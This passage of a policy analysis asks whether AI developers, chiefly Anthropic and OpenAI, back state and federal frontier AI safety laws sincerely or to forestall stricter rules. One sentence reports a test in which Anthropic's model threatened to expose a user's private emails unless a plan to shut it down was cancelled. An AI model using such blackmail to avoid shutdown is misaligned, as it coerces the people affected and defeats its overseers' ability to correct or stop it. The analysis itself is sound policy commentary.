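Anthropic's support probably mattered more in Massachusetts than in Illinois, where OpenAI was on the same side. If opponents called the evaluations unworkable, sponsors could point to a leading developer willing to undergo them. Anthropic also spent money on the poll. *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) reported that employees gave to candidates and political committees while legislators were considering the rules, but those donations are not evidence of what the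 company itself was willing to spend.

The endorsement is thus good evidence that Anthropic is not forestalling, but the bill's uncertain future weakens that evidence. Under the more cautious of the invented likelihoods used earlier, backing the stricter bill raises an observer's confidence that a company is not forestalling to 67%. Anthropic had also backed the stricter bill in Illinois, which would raise the figure to 80% if the two choices were independent. They are not fully independent, because a company seeking credit for supporting strict bills would back them in both states, so the figure should lie between 67% and 80%.

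OpenAI declined to back the stricter option, which lowers the same observer's confidence from 50% to 31%. That drop may be too large, because OpenAI has wanted matching state laws since at least 2025, which would have given it a reason to resist the provision even if it did not fear stricter regulation. Still, it endorsed the mild version before the vote and tried to replace the strict one afterwards, as we would expect from a company trying to forestall stricter regulation.

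If the bill expires in January, Anthropic will have to decide whether to campaign for evaluations again. It will already have received credit for supporting them once. Campaigning again, and doing so before the House votes, would be stronger evidence against the forestalling hypothesis than the first endorsement.

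## Federal bills and the trade of transparency for preemption

Congress could end the dispute in Massachusetts by taking the decision away from the state. Most serious federal proposals on frontier AI would impose some federal duties on developers and, in exchange, bar states from imposing their own.

OpenAI made an early version of this offer to the White House in March 2025, proposing that companies that voluntarily let the federal government test their models be exempt from state rules. Because the testing was voluntary, states would have lost legal powers without companies taking on any legal duty. Some competitors asked for less. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, Amazon complained about a patchwork of state rules without explicitly asking for preemption, and Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention preemption.

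Preemption is valuable to a developer because it removes many chances for a strict law at once. In an invented example, five states each have a 20% chance of passing a strict law and Congress has a 10% chance. One strict law anywhere would cost the developer 100, because it sells the same model nationwide. The chance of at least one strict law is 1 − 0.8⁵ × 0.9, or 70.5%.

| Federal law that passes first | Chance of a strict law later | Developer's expected cost |
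| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.5% | 70.5 |
| Floor that costs 20 | 70.5% | 0.295 × 20 + 0.705 × 100 = 76 |
| Ceiling that costs 20 | 10% | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28 |
| Ceiling that costs 60 | 10% | 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 100 = 64 |

A developer trying to forestall strict laws would accept a ceiling that cost it up to about 67, but it would gain from a floor only if the floor made states less interested in going further. Support for a fairly demanding federal bill is therefore weak evidence against forestalling if the bill is also a ceiling. But wanting a ceiling doesn't prove that a company is forestalling, since a sincere company may also dislike conflicting state rules.

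### The moratorium attempts of 2025

In 2025, Congress considered a budget bill provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years and imposed no duties on developers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the provision covered laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, so it reached far beyond laws on catastrophic risks.

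American Edge, a lobbying group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, told reporters it was spending a seven-figure sum on ads supporting the moratorium. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* listed state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents.

Senators tried to save the moratorium by weakening it. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) reported that they cut it to five years and applied it only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal funding for AI infrastructure and broadband. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, then negotiated exceptions for laws on children's online safety and the use of people's images. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group,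 still opposed a moratorium in any form, according to a statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reported that Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Democrats in an amendment to remove the moratorium, and that the amendment passed by 99 to 1 on 1 July.

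Anthropic opposed the moratorium in public and in private. Albergotti reported the private campaign in *Anthropic has been lobbying Congress to oppose a bill*. On 5 June, Dario Amodei argued in *The New York Times* for a federal transparency standard instead of the moratorium. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* summarises his evidence, including a test in which Anthropic's newest model threatened to expose a user's private emails unless the operator cancelled a plan to shut it down. Amodei noted that leading developers published safety policies although no law required it.

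This is better evidence about Anthropic than its endorsement of SB 53 three months later. The moratorium would have protected Anthropic from state laws without any obligation in return, and the company lobbied against it while the outcome was still uncertain. But Amodei also wrote that a federal transparency standard could supersede state laws once it existed. So in 2025 Anthropic was willing to accept preemption of state laws in return for a transparency mandate, which is a fairly mild law. By June 2026 it wanted much more. Sunil reported that it had asked Congress to require independent safety tests of developers' most powerful models.

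House leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill in late 2025, but failed again. Republican majority leader Steve Scalise conceded that the bill wasn't the "best place" for it, and the text released on 7 December left it out, according to Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026). Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* noted that supporters had twice sought preemption without a meaningful federal standard, and that child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, the right-wing figure Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders had united against them both times. The defeats gave supporters of preemption a practical reason to offer federal duties in return.

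### OpenAI's blueprint and reverse federalism

OpenAI made a much better offer on 2 June 2026, when it published a blueprint for a federal law. Congress would make the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws national and then preempt state rules on the same risks, which would be the last step in OpenAI's reverse federalism. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, hire independent auditors every year, and submit new models before release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body.

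The blueprint is a real change from March 2025, when OpenAI proposed voluntary testing. It also accepts liability for severe harms with no blanket protection, although two months earlier OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill with a broad liability shield.

The testing duty is weaker than it first appears. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) notes that CAISI could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. If developers finished ten models while CAISI had the staff to test six, they could release four without a completed government test.

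Khan's main finding is that OpenAI specified preemption in far more detail than how to measure risk. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI that speeds up its own development). OpenAI proposed that CAISI develop the methods later with the companies it would be testing. The blueprint does not define "severe risk", although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. These gaps could take years to fill. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had not settled on a definition of the incidents companies must report.

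If Congress displaced state laws before the federal system worked, developers might spend years bound by neither. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until CAISI had published its methods and auditors were ready. A company that mainly wanted uniform rules should have little objection to this delay, because the existing state laws are already similar.

Khan also questions the plan to create a private industry of assessors. She argues that government assessors might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. The annual audit would not fix weak disclosure either, because auditors would not check whether a company's public reports were complete or its redactions justified.

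In his July essay, Lehane asked Congress to require audits, incident reports, strong security and whistleblower protections, and warned states against "policy creep" beyond what Illinois had required. He wanted states to keep experimenting in other areas, such as youth protection, electricity and AI education.

Under reverse federalism, if Congress later copies the state laws and preempts further ones, each state law that OpenAI supports helps set a future federal ceiling. The strategy raised that ceiling when Illinois added audits. It would also explain why OpenAI resisted independent evaluation in Massachusetts, since a duty that one large state adopted could become part of the national standard.

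### The Great American AI Act

Two days after the blueprint, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, while Trahan had favoured more AI oversight. The draft would give CAISI $100 million a year and regulatory powers, and in return would ban states for three years from "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

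Developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, much as in California. Large developers would also have needed a review every six months by a licensed independent verification organisation, a private group that judges whether a company's precautions are adequate. This duty is heavier than Illinois's audit requirement.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary from the legal research group LawAI, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety. Much of his argument concerns the power to make detailed regulations. Companies in Illinois will choose and pay their auditors under only general standards, so he expected auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. CAISI could prevent this by setting minimum standards and withdrawing licences. Federal officials could also set a minimum quality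 for safety frameworks such as xAI's, which complied with California's law but gave only a cursory description of the company's precautions.

He nevertheless concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written, because of its preemption clause. Courts have usually looked at what a state law does in practice, not just its wording. The Supreme Court, for example, struck down a California ban on some meat sales because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which only federal law could regulate. A state chatbot law might fail in the same way if a company could comply only by changing how it trained its model. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly displace parts of a Texas law against AI-generated child abuse material without offering any child protections in return.

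Bullock was more worried about the laws that states had not yet written. He expected that as models became more dangerous, states would pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. State laws have also been much easier to pass than federal ones, so a federal framework that was adequate in 2026 could stay in place long after it became inadequate. The three-year limit partly addresses this objection, because states would regain their powers unless Congress extended the ban. But the ban would still cover the years he was worried about.

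Bullock thought it would be very reasonable for Congress to displace only the state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, if it replaced them with stronger federal ones. This is a good standard for judging a federal bill, because a bill that meets it takes from states only the powers that the federal government takes up.

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the Obernolte–Trahan draft. Insurance Journal (2026) quoted a complaint by Public Citizen, a consumer group, that the draft left oversight largely to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to act. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents major technology companies, praised the draft. Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026) reported on a separate effort to combine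 preemption with rules on children and creators, and judged that the Obernolte–Trahan proposal was not the likely vehicle for AI policy in this Congress.

### How the FRONTIER Act changed the exchange

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a shorter bill based on the draft's safety provisions. It gave the government a stronger power and preempted fewer kinds of state law, but the preemption was permanent.

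| Issue | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside checks | Licensed verifiers review large developers every six months | Auditors check large developers every year; licensed verifiers also report on the very largest at least every six months |
| Who licenses verifiers | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Power to suspend a model | None | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
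| Normal deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees who report violations of federal AI law | No protection |
| State rules displaced | Those "specifically regulating" the development of AI models | Those on developers' risk disclosures, outside audits and verification, and incident reports |
| Length of preemption | Three years | No expiry date |

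The narrower scope addresses much of Bullock's objection. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce general laws, including ordinary negligence law. They could apparently also ban releases that pose an unreasonable risk, as New York's legislature voted to do in 2025, because such a ban falls outside the three areas. But a court might find that a state ban conflicted with the federal power to suspend models. Massachusetts could not require independent evaluation of the kind proposed there, because it clearly falls within the second area.

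States would keep a role in enforcement, since their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

The lack of an expiry date makes Bullock's other worry more serious. If the federal rules became outdated, states could not add stronger disclosure or evaluation duties until Congress let them. Officials could also raise the computing threshold that defines a frontier model, but not lower it. This is backwards, because better algorithms can let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing power.

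The bill also has the timing problem that Khan identified in OpenAI's blueprint. Its ban on state rules would take effect immediately, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors. The licensed reviews would start later, a year after the government licensed the first verifier able to take the work. The ban refers to "new" obligations, which a court might read as sparing existing state laws, but the sponsors listed the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would displace.

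#### What a verifier would judge

The very largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a licensed verifier. The verifier would have access to their staff, systems and unredacted records, and would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. This is better than letting the developer see the findings first, when it could press for changes.

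The verifier would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard could be lenient. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $20 billion, so the model passes. A $1 billion safeguard that halved that risk would prevent $10 billion in expected harm, but the developer wouldn't need it to meet the standard.

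A developer that failed the standard would not necessarily have to improve, either. It would have to describe its planned response, and the verifier would give an opinion on whether that was enough. The bill penalises developers for denying access, withholding reports or misleading the government, but not for leaving a risk too high. Bullock had found the same weakness in the June draft.

Verifiers would also be immune from most lawsuits over a disaster caused by a model they had assessed. This could attract more firms to the work, but it would remove one reason to be careful, so the public would depend heavily on officials being willing to withdraw licences.

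#### The power to suspend a model

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model for up to 45 days while preparing a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings. Disobeying an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

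None of the state laws contains a power this strong, but it is only for emergencies. The Secretary would have to find that a catastrophe, on much the same scale as in California's law, was present or impending. Developers could seek a quick hearing, and the government would have to provide adequate evidence for its order.

The same section would also protect developers by barring anyone else in the federal government, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026, as Bullock describes, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from public use. The administration lifted the controls around the end of the month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trahan complained that officials were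 "deciding company by company" who got access to new models (Tech Policy Press, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Even a developer that disliked regulation could therefore prefer the bill's suspension power to having no law.

### What the developers said about the federal bills

Writing for OpenAI, Lehane called the Obernolte–Trahan proposal "a productive step forward" and said many of its provisions deserved support. He wrote this eight days before the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, so he was praising a draft that included no power to suspend a model. OpenAI's own blueprint didn't include that power either. His praise is consistent with both sincere support for federal oversight and a wish for preemption, so it does little to distinguish between them.

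Anthropic's framework, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse the release of models that failed tests. Anthropic's position was better than OpenAI's by the second of the five tests, because it asked for a heavier duty in return for the same preemption. But this was a published proposal, which risks less for a company than supporting a bill that might pass.

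Neither company offered to support a federal law that left states free to go further. Such an offer would be much stronger evidence against the forestalling hypothesis because, in the example above, only a company that was not trying to forestall strict laws would have much reason to make it.

### The Senate talks

The most serious negotiations moved to the Senate in September 2026. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune, were working on the only bill thought to have a chance of passing before 2027. Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna wanted to go further. Sanders was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and Khanna called for certification of new models and criminal penalties for companies.

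The Senate bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and let the government block unsafe models, subject to court challenge. It would also override state AI laws. Stan (2026), relaying a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted that the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

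OpenAI urged Congress to act before it adjourned. On 9 September, Lehane called for "meaningful action over policy perfection" and warned that the policy window was open "for now". A company would write this if it feared AI's growing capabilities, but also if it expected worse terms later. The appeal would be better evidence of OpenAI's motive if Lehane had named the parts of the bill that OpenAI disliked but would accept.

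By 29 September, the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said the senators still lacked a bipartisan agreement, so the committee would have to take up any bill in the lame-duck session. Any such bill, like the FRONTIER Act, will expire if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

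The senators later came close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, a short summary of Punchbowl's reporting. Anthropic wanted developers to publicly disclose the risks of their systems, and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions.

The first demand would have made the bill stricter, and the second would have weakened enforcement. The objection is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's proposal to let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic may have accepted a power to block models after defined tests, but not a broader one held by the department that had just forced it to withdraw Fable 5. Even so, this is evidence against the company, because it reportedly helped delay a strong enforcement power when a bill was close. The evidence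 is limited, since it comes from anonymous sources and the bill would also have overridden state laws that Anthropic wanted to protect.

### Does the White House Accord replace a law?

On 29 September, the day Everett and Gold reported the stalemate, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

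The Accord could prepare the way for a law. The companies will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them, which should give the auditors experience and make it harder to argue that nobody can do the work. The January standards could supply some of the detail missing from OpenAI's blueprint. The Accord also leaves state laws in place, so states give up nothing in exchange for it.

But the commitments do not create legal penalties or a power to suspend models, both of which the FRONTIER Act would create. The schedule is also awkward, because companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Meta had refused to sign any part of the EU Code but joined the Accord, which suggests that the Accord asks for less or gives companies more discretion over how to comply. A sincere company and one trying to forestall regulation would both probably sign on such terms.

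Trump's position made a substitute for legislation more likely. On 14 September, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported that Trump disagreed with Thune, his party's Senate leader, about the need for legislation. Nine days later, Thune told Kight that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). The Accord let Trump respond to public concern without accepting a law. It also included most of the leading American developers, which is close to the industry-wide participation that had the strongest effect in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments.

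So far, though, the Accord does not seem to have displaced a federal law. The senators had reached their stalemate before Trump signed the Accord, and they kept negotiating afterwards. The dispute that reportedly stopped them was over disclosure and injunctions, not whether voluntary commitments were enough.

The companies' conduct in 2027 will be better evidence. If they support a bill that makes the January standards compulsory, the Accord will have served as a first step toward law. If they instead ask Massachusetts or Congress to accept the Accord in place of new rules, much as OpenAI asked California to accept the EU Code, they will be using it as a substitute.

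## Anthropic's draft federal bill and its defence

In June 2026 Anthropic publicly asked Congress for mandatory testing of frontier models and a way to block dangerous ones. In October *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. AI safety advocates said the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before the House. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later described the draft as an attempt to turn the June proposal into legislative language, so it can be compared with that proposal.

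### The June framework

Anthropic (2026) called its proposal the Advanced AI Framework. It would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's main requests were compulsory independent testing and legal authority to block or delay dangerous deployments.

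Developers would assess four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Every six months they would publish a risk report explaining their reasoning fully enough for an outsider to reach a similar conclusion. An independent evaluator would then see the unredacted report, examine the most capable models and publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the report. The Massachusetts provision that Anthropic supported in the summer follows this design so closely that its drafters probably worked from the framework or the same source.

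The framework offered Congress a range of options for blocking models. A government agency could act if a developer skipped a required evaluation, used an unqualified evaluator or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from deploying further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to seek these remedies in court, perhaps with an exception for temporary emergency orders that would lapse unless a court upheld them.

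Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that President Trump had been urging Congress to supersede state AI rules. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic replied that Congress should do so only with a law "at least as strong" as the framework, and that preemption should be "surgical". The framework would limit preemption to the functions Congress took over, such as catastrophic-risk testing, and resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states. Complying with the federal law would not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law.

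These are good conditions, but the framework gave developers 15 days to report incidents, when New York had already enacted a 72-hour deadline and the Illinois legislature had passed one. A federal law could therefore include everything Anthropic asked for and still replace a state's 72-hour deadline with a 15-day one.

### What the draft contained

*Politico* published the draft on 16 October. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document, marked as last edited on 29 September, with an empty findings section and brackets or blanks in place of penalties and funding. The text does not name Anthropic, and Rijo could not confirm who wrote it, but Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, acknowledged that Anthropic had shared it with a small number of congressional offices.

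The draft would make the Commerce Department the regulator and require outside evaluations every 180 days. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would register with the department and could take payment from the developer, as long as the amount did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to tell the department about an imminent risk within 72 hours.

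To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court in Washington, which could initially suspend the model for 45 days. The risk would have to be imminent, exceed California's thresholds ($1 billion in damage, or 50 deaths or serious injuries), and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to Hashim, the department would have to make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

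The draft would also have barred states from making their own rules on safety disclosure, outside evaluation or incident reporting, though they would have kept their laws on children, privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. Anthropic was therefore circulating a federal draft that would have displaced the outside evaluation requirement it was supporting in Massachusetts.

### The draft and the FRONTIER Act

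The table sets the draft beside the June framework and the FRONTIER Act, in the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives.

| Issue | June framework | Leaked draft | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute that brings a model under the law | Above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
| Who qualifies as an evaluator | Government publishes standards and explores licensing | Evaluators register and certify themselves | Commerce licenses verifiers for the very largest developers |
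| Who can stop a model | Several options, including an agency or a court | A court, if Commerce petitions | The Secretary of Commerce, with a quick hearing for the developer |
| Size of catastrophe | In line with California's law | Over $1 billion or 50 casualties | Over $1 billion or 50 casualties |
| Updating the rules | Annual review of coverage, and possibly wider rulemaking | No power to set standards for evaluators or safe models | Officials set and update minimum standards |
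| State power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Not among the functions listed for preemption | Barred | Apparently kept |
| Automated AI research | A listed risk | Includes provisions on it | Not a listed risk |

The FRONTIER Act shares some of the draft's most widely reported features, including the damage thresholds in the headline of TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). It also lets developers pay their annual auditors on the same condition that the draft set for evaluators. However, the Act's list of dangers is wider, because it also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight.

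Licensing is a more important difference. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have to submit its methods to officials, and it would lose its licence if models it had assessed turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Leniency could therefore put a verifier out of business. Evaluators under Anthropic's draft would certify themselves, so a lenient one would face no such threat, and developers would have good reason to hire it again.

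The draft was stronger in other places. Hashim, who was very critical of it, credited it with good rules on company security and with ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research. The FRONTIER Act's list of risks omits automated research, which is a serious gap because a company's internal model could help build a much more dangerous successor before the public had access to either. The draft also had a lower computing threshold. It would cover a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which the FRONTIER Act would not, and officials could not lower the Act's threshold to include it.

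These provisions would also bind Anthropic. A company that wanted only the weakest law it could get would have had little reason to write them, so the draft is not simply a weaker version of the House bill.

### The critics' case

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI argued that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic had made nearly the same point in its June framework, where it warned of "evaluator shopping". It suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and assign good ones to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases, and that funding be pooled so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. Anthropic therefore already knew of the problem and some possible remedies when it wrote a draft that let evaluators certify themselves.

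Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it required the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model in use. He also thought the draft would probably make court orders against frontier models harder to get than under existing law, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

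Calvin is right that the draft would have removed powers that states now have. States have largely not used those powers, since none of the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws includes a release ban. The draft's effect on federal powers is less clear. Stanciuc reported that it barred any other agency or official from suspending a model, while Cimino said it did not replace export controls or other national security powers. Both could be right if the bar applied only to suspensions under the proposed law, but the difference matters because the government had used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June.

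Hashim made the explicit charge of forestalling. He argued that the draft would displace stronger state laws, including ones that states had yet to pass, while giving Commerce no power to tighten the federal rules, so any improvement would need a new act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that if Congress displaces many state laws, it should at least set up federal regulation that can adapt as AI changes.

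How much that rigidity matters depends on how often Congress acts. If Congress has a 20% chance each year of passing a stricter AI law, the chance that the original rules are still in force after three years is 0.8³, or 51%. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would review the minimum standards for safety frameworks every year. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had recently said that AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027, so three years is a long time by the company's own reckoning. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it asked for regulators to be able to update the rules.

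Hashim also objected to the timing. The House sponsors wrote the FRONTIER Act before most of the summer's hacking incidents became public, while Anthropic offered something weaker after those incidents had increased support for regulation. Two weeks before Anthropic last edited its text, Stan had reported that senators were discussing a bill with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. Stricter options were therefore under consideration, so the draft counts against the company on the second of the five tests.

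Bullock had already judged the FRONTIER Act's predecessor harmful on balance because of its preemption clause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's draft. He called it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing.

The critics also suggested a motive other than forestalling. Hashim thought Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after being targeted by a capricious government. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone.

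That fear would explain the need for a court order and the lack of rulemaking power. It might also explain self-certification, since a hostile department could refuse a licence to any evaluator that gave Anthropic a favourable report. But it does not explain why the draft took powers from state legislatures and courts, which had not forced Anthropic to withdraw a model. A wish for a national ceiling explains that clause better.

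### Anthropic's first replies

An Anthropic spokesperson told *Politico* that the draft included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot. Within days, Cimino said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

In his full statement, which Mowshowitz reproduced, he said federal policymakers had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill. He said some ideas were missing because Anthropic was still working out whether it could turn them into law. On preemption, he said the revised text would make it clearer that states had a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model. He added that the bill included preemption partly because some members of Congress were very reluctant to pass a law that did not limit regulation somewhere.

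The political point is reasonable, because even a perfect bill protects nobody if it cannot pass. But Cimino also said that since 2024 Anthropic had accepted preemption only in return for a very strong federal standard, although in 2025 Amodei had been willing to accept it in return for a transparency mandate. Anthropic now asks for more in return for preemption than it did then, which is to its credit.

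Cimino compared the draft with the Atomic Energy Act and the federal rules for high-risk medical devices, both of which displace some state rules. The comparison helps the critics more than him. A nuclear plant needs a federal licence to operate, and a high-risk device usually needs federal approval before sale. In both fields the states lost powers to a regulator that could refuse permission and update its requirements. Anthropic's draft would have taken powers from the states without letting Commerce do either.

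He defended the damage thresholds by pointing out that they came from California law and would not protect companies from liability, but agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz replied that the thresholds had always been a compromise, and that legislators could now judge them against real incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face. That is a good reason to lower the thresholds in both the draft and the FRONTIER Act.

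Cimino said that courts should be able to act quickly on blocking, as they can in urgent cases of workplace or chemical danger, but that the power was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz agreed that abuse was a serious concern, but argued that ordinary workplace hazards are a poor guide to dangers that might be irreversible, and that even US workplace-safety law lets officials get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He also noted that the evaluator, whom the developer chooses, would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

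Calvin then published a longer list of complaints about Anthropic's conduct, and Amodei replied in October. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled some of the items better, including the draft, but defended its overall record.

### Amodei's December account

Amodei gave a fuller explanation in early December, in a post that 凤凰网 published in Chinese translation. He said that congressional offices had asked for the framework in legislative form, and that he had told his team to go ahead to show that Anthropic meant what it said in public. He did not consider the result a complete bill, or even an opening position in a negotiation.

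He accepted responsibility for two mistakes: Anthropic had packaged the language so that it looked like a finished bill, and the text was too broad on preemption. He added that he had not read the text. In 2024 he had spent weeks on SB 1047, reading the bill repeatedly and drafting alternatives himself. He said he would have given the federal text the same attention if it had been a serious attempt to pass a law.

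This makes it less likely that Amodei personally planned to use the draft to forestall stricter rules, but it is weaker evidence about the company. Anthropic gave the text to people who write federal law, and they could have copied a clause from it whether or not Amodei had read it. His explanation also contains a tension, because he wanted the draft to prove that Anthropic was serious but did not think the effort serious enough to need his attention. The spokesperson said in October that Congress should act on the draft's policies, which also fits poorly with Amodei's description of the draft as less than an opening position.

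If the problems were careless errors, some should have made the draft stricter than the framework. Of the five notable changes, four favoured developers: the absence of standards for evaluators, the lack of power to update the rules, the bar on state suspensions and the one-sided instruction to the court. The fifth made the draft stricter by adding a 72-hour deadline for evaluators to report an imminent risk. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, at least four of the five would favour developers about 19% of the time. The imbalance therefore does not prove a deliberate pattern, but it is a reason to doubt that the draft was a neutral translation of the framework.

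The Massachusetts Senate's provision is a better comparison because it used nearly the same evaluation duty as the framework and required the attorney general to publish qualification standards for evaluators. The framework could therefore become legislation without losing those standards.

Amodei also said that Anthropic was the first large AI company to move from supporting transparency rules to supporting testing and audits with a real power to block releases. This is correct only for the combination of testing, audits and a power to block. OpenAI's blueprint had proposed federal testing and annual audits eight days before Anthropic's framework, but without that power.

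### Do courts make regulators more rigorous?

Amodei defended the court requirement by arguing that an agency with a blanket power to block releases does not have to follow a disciplined process and may become lax about what it approves. An agency that must explain its decisions to a court tends to be more careful, he wrote, so a rule that sounds lenient can be strict in practice. He asked critics not to assume that every such disagreement came from Anthropic's commercial interests, since the company's experience of training and releasing models could help it foresee bad incentives.

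This argument has some merit. When the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5, critics complained that officials were deciding access company by company. If the department had needed to give a judge its evidence, it would probably have had to explain what made that model more dangerous than others and what Anthropic could do about it. Courts also make it harder for a government to threaten a developer for unrelated political reasons.

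But Amodei's argument is about an agency that approves models, and under Anthropic's draft the Commerce Department would not approve models. A developer could release a model unless a court stopped it. Officials would have to justify themselves to a judge only if they tried to block a release, not if they ignored a dangerous model, so the easiest way for them to avoid losing in court would be to bring fewer cases.

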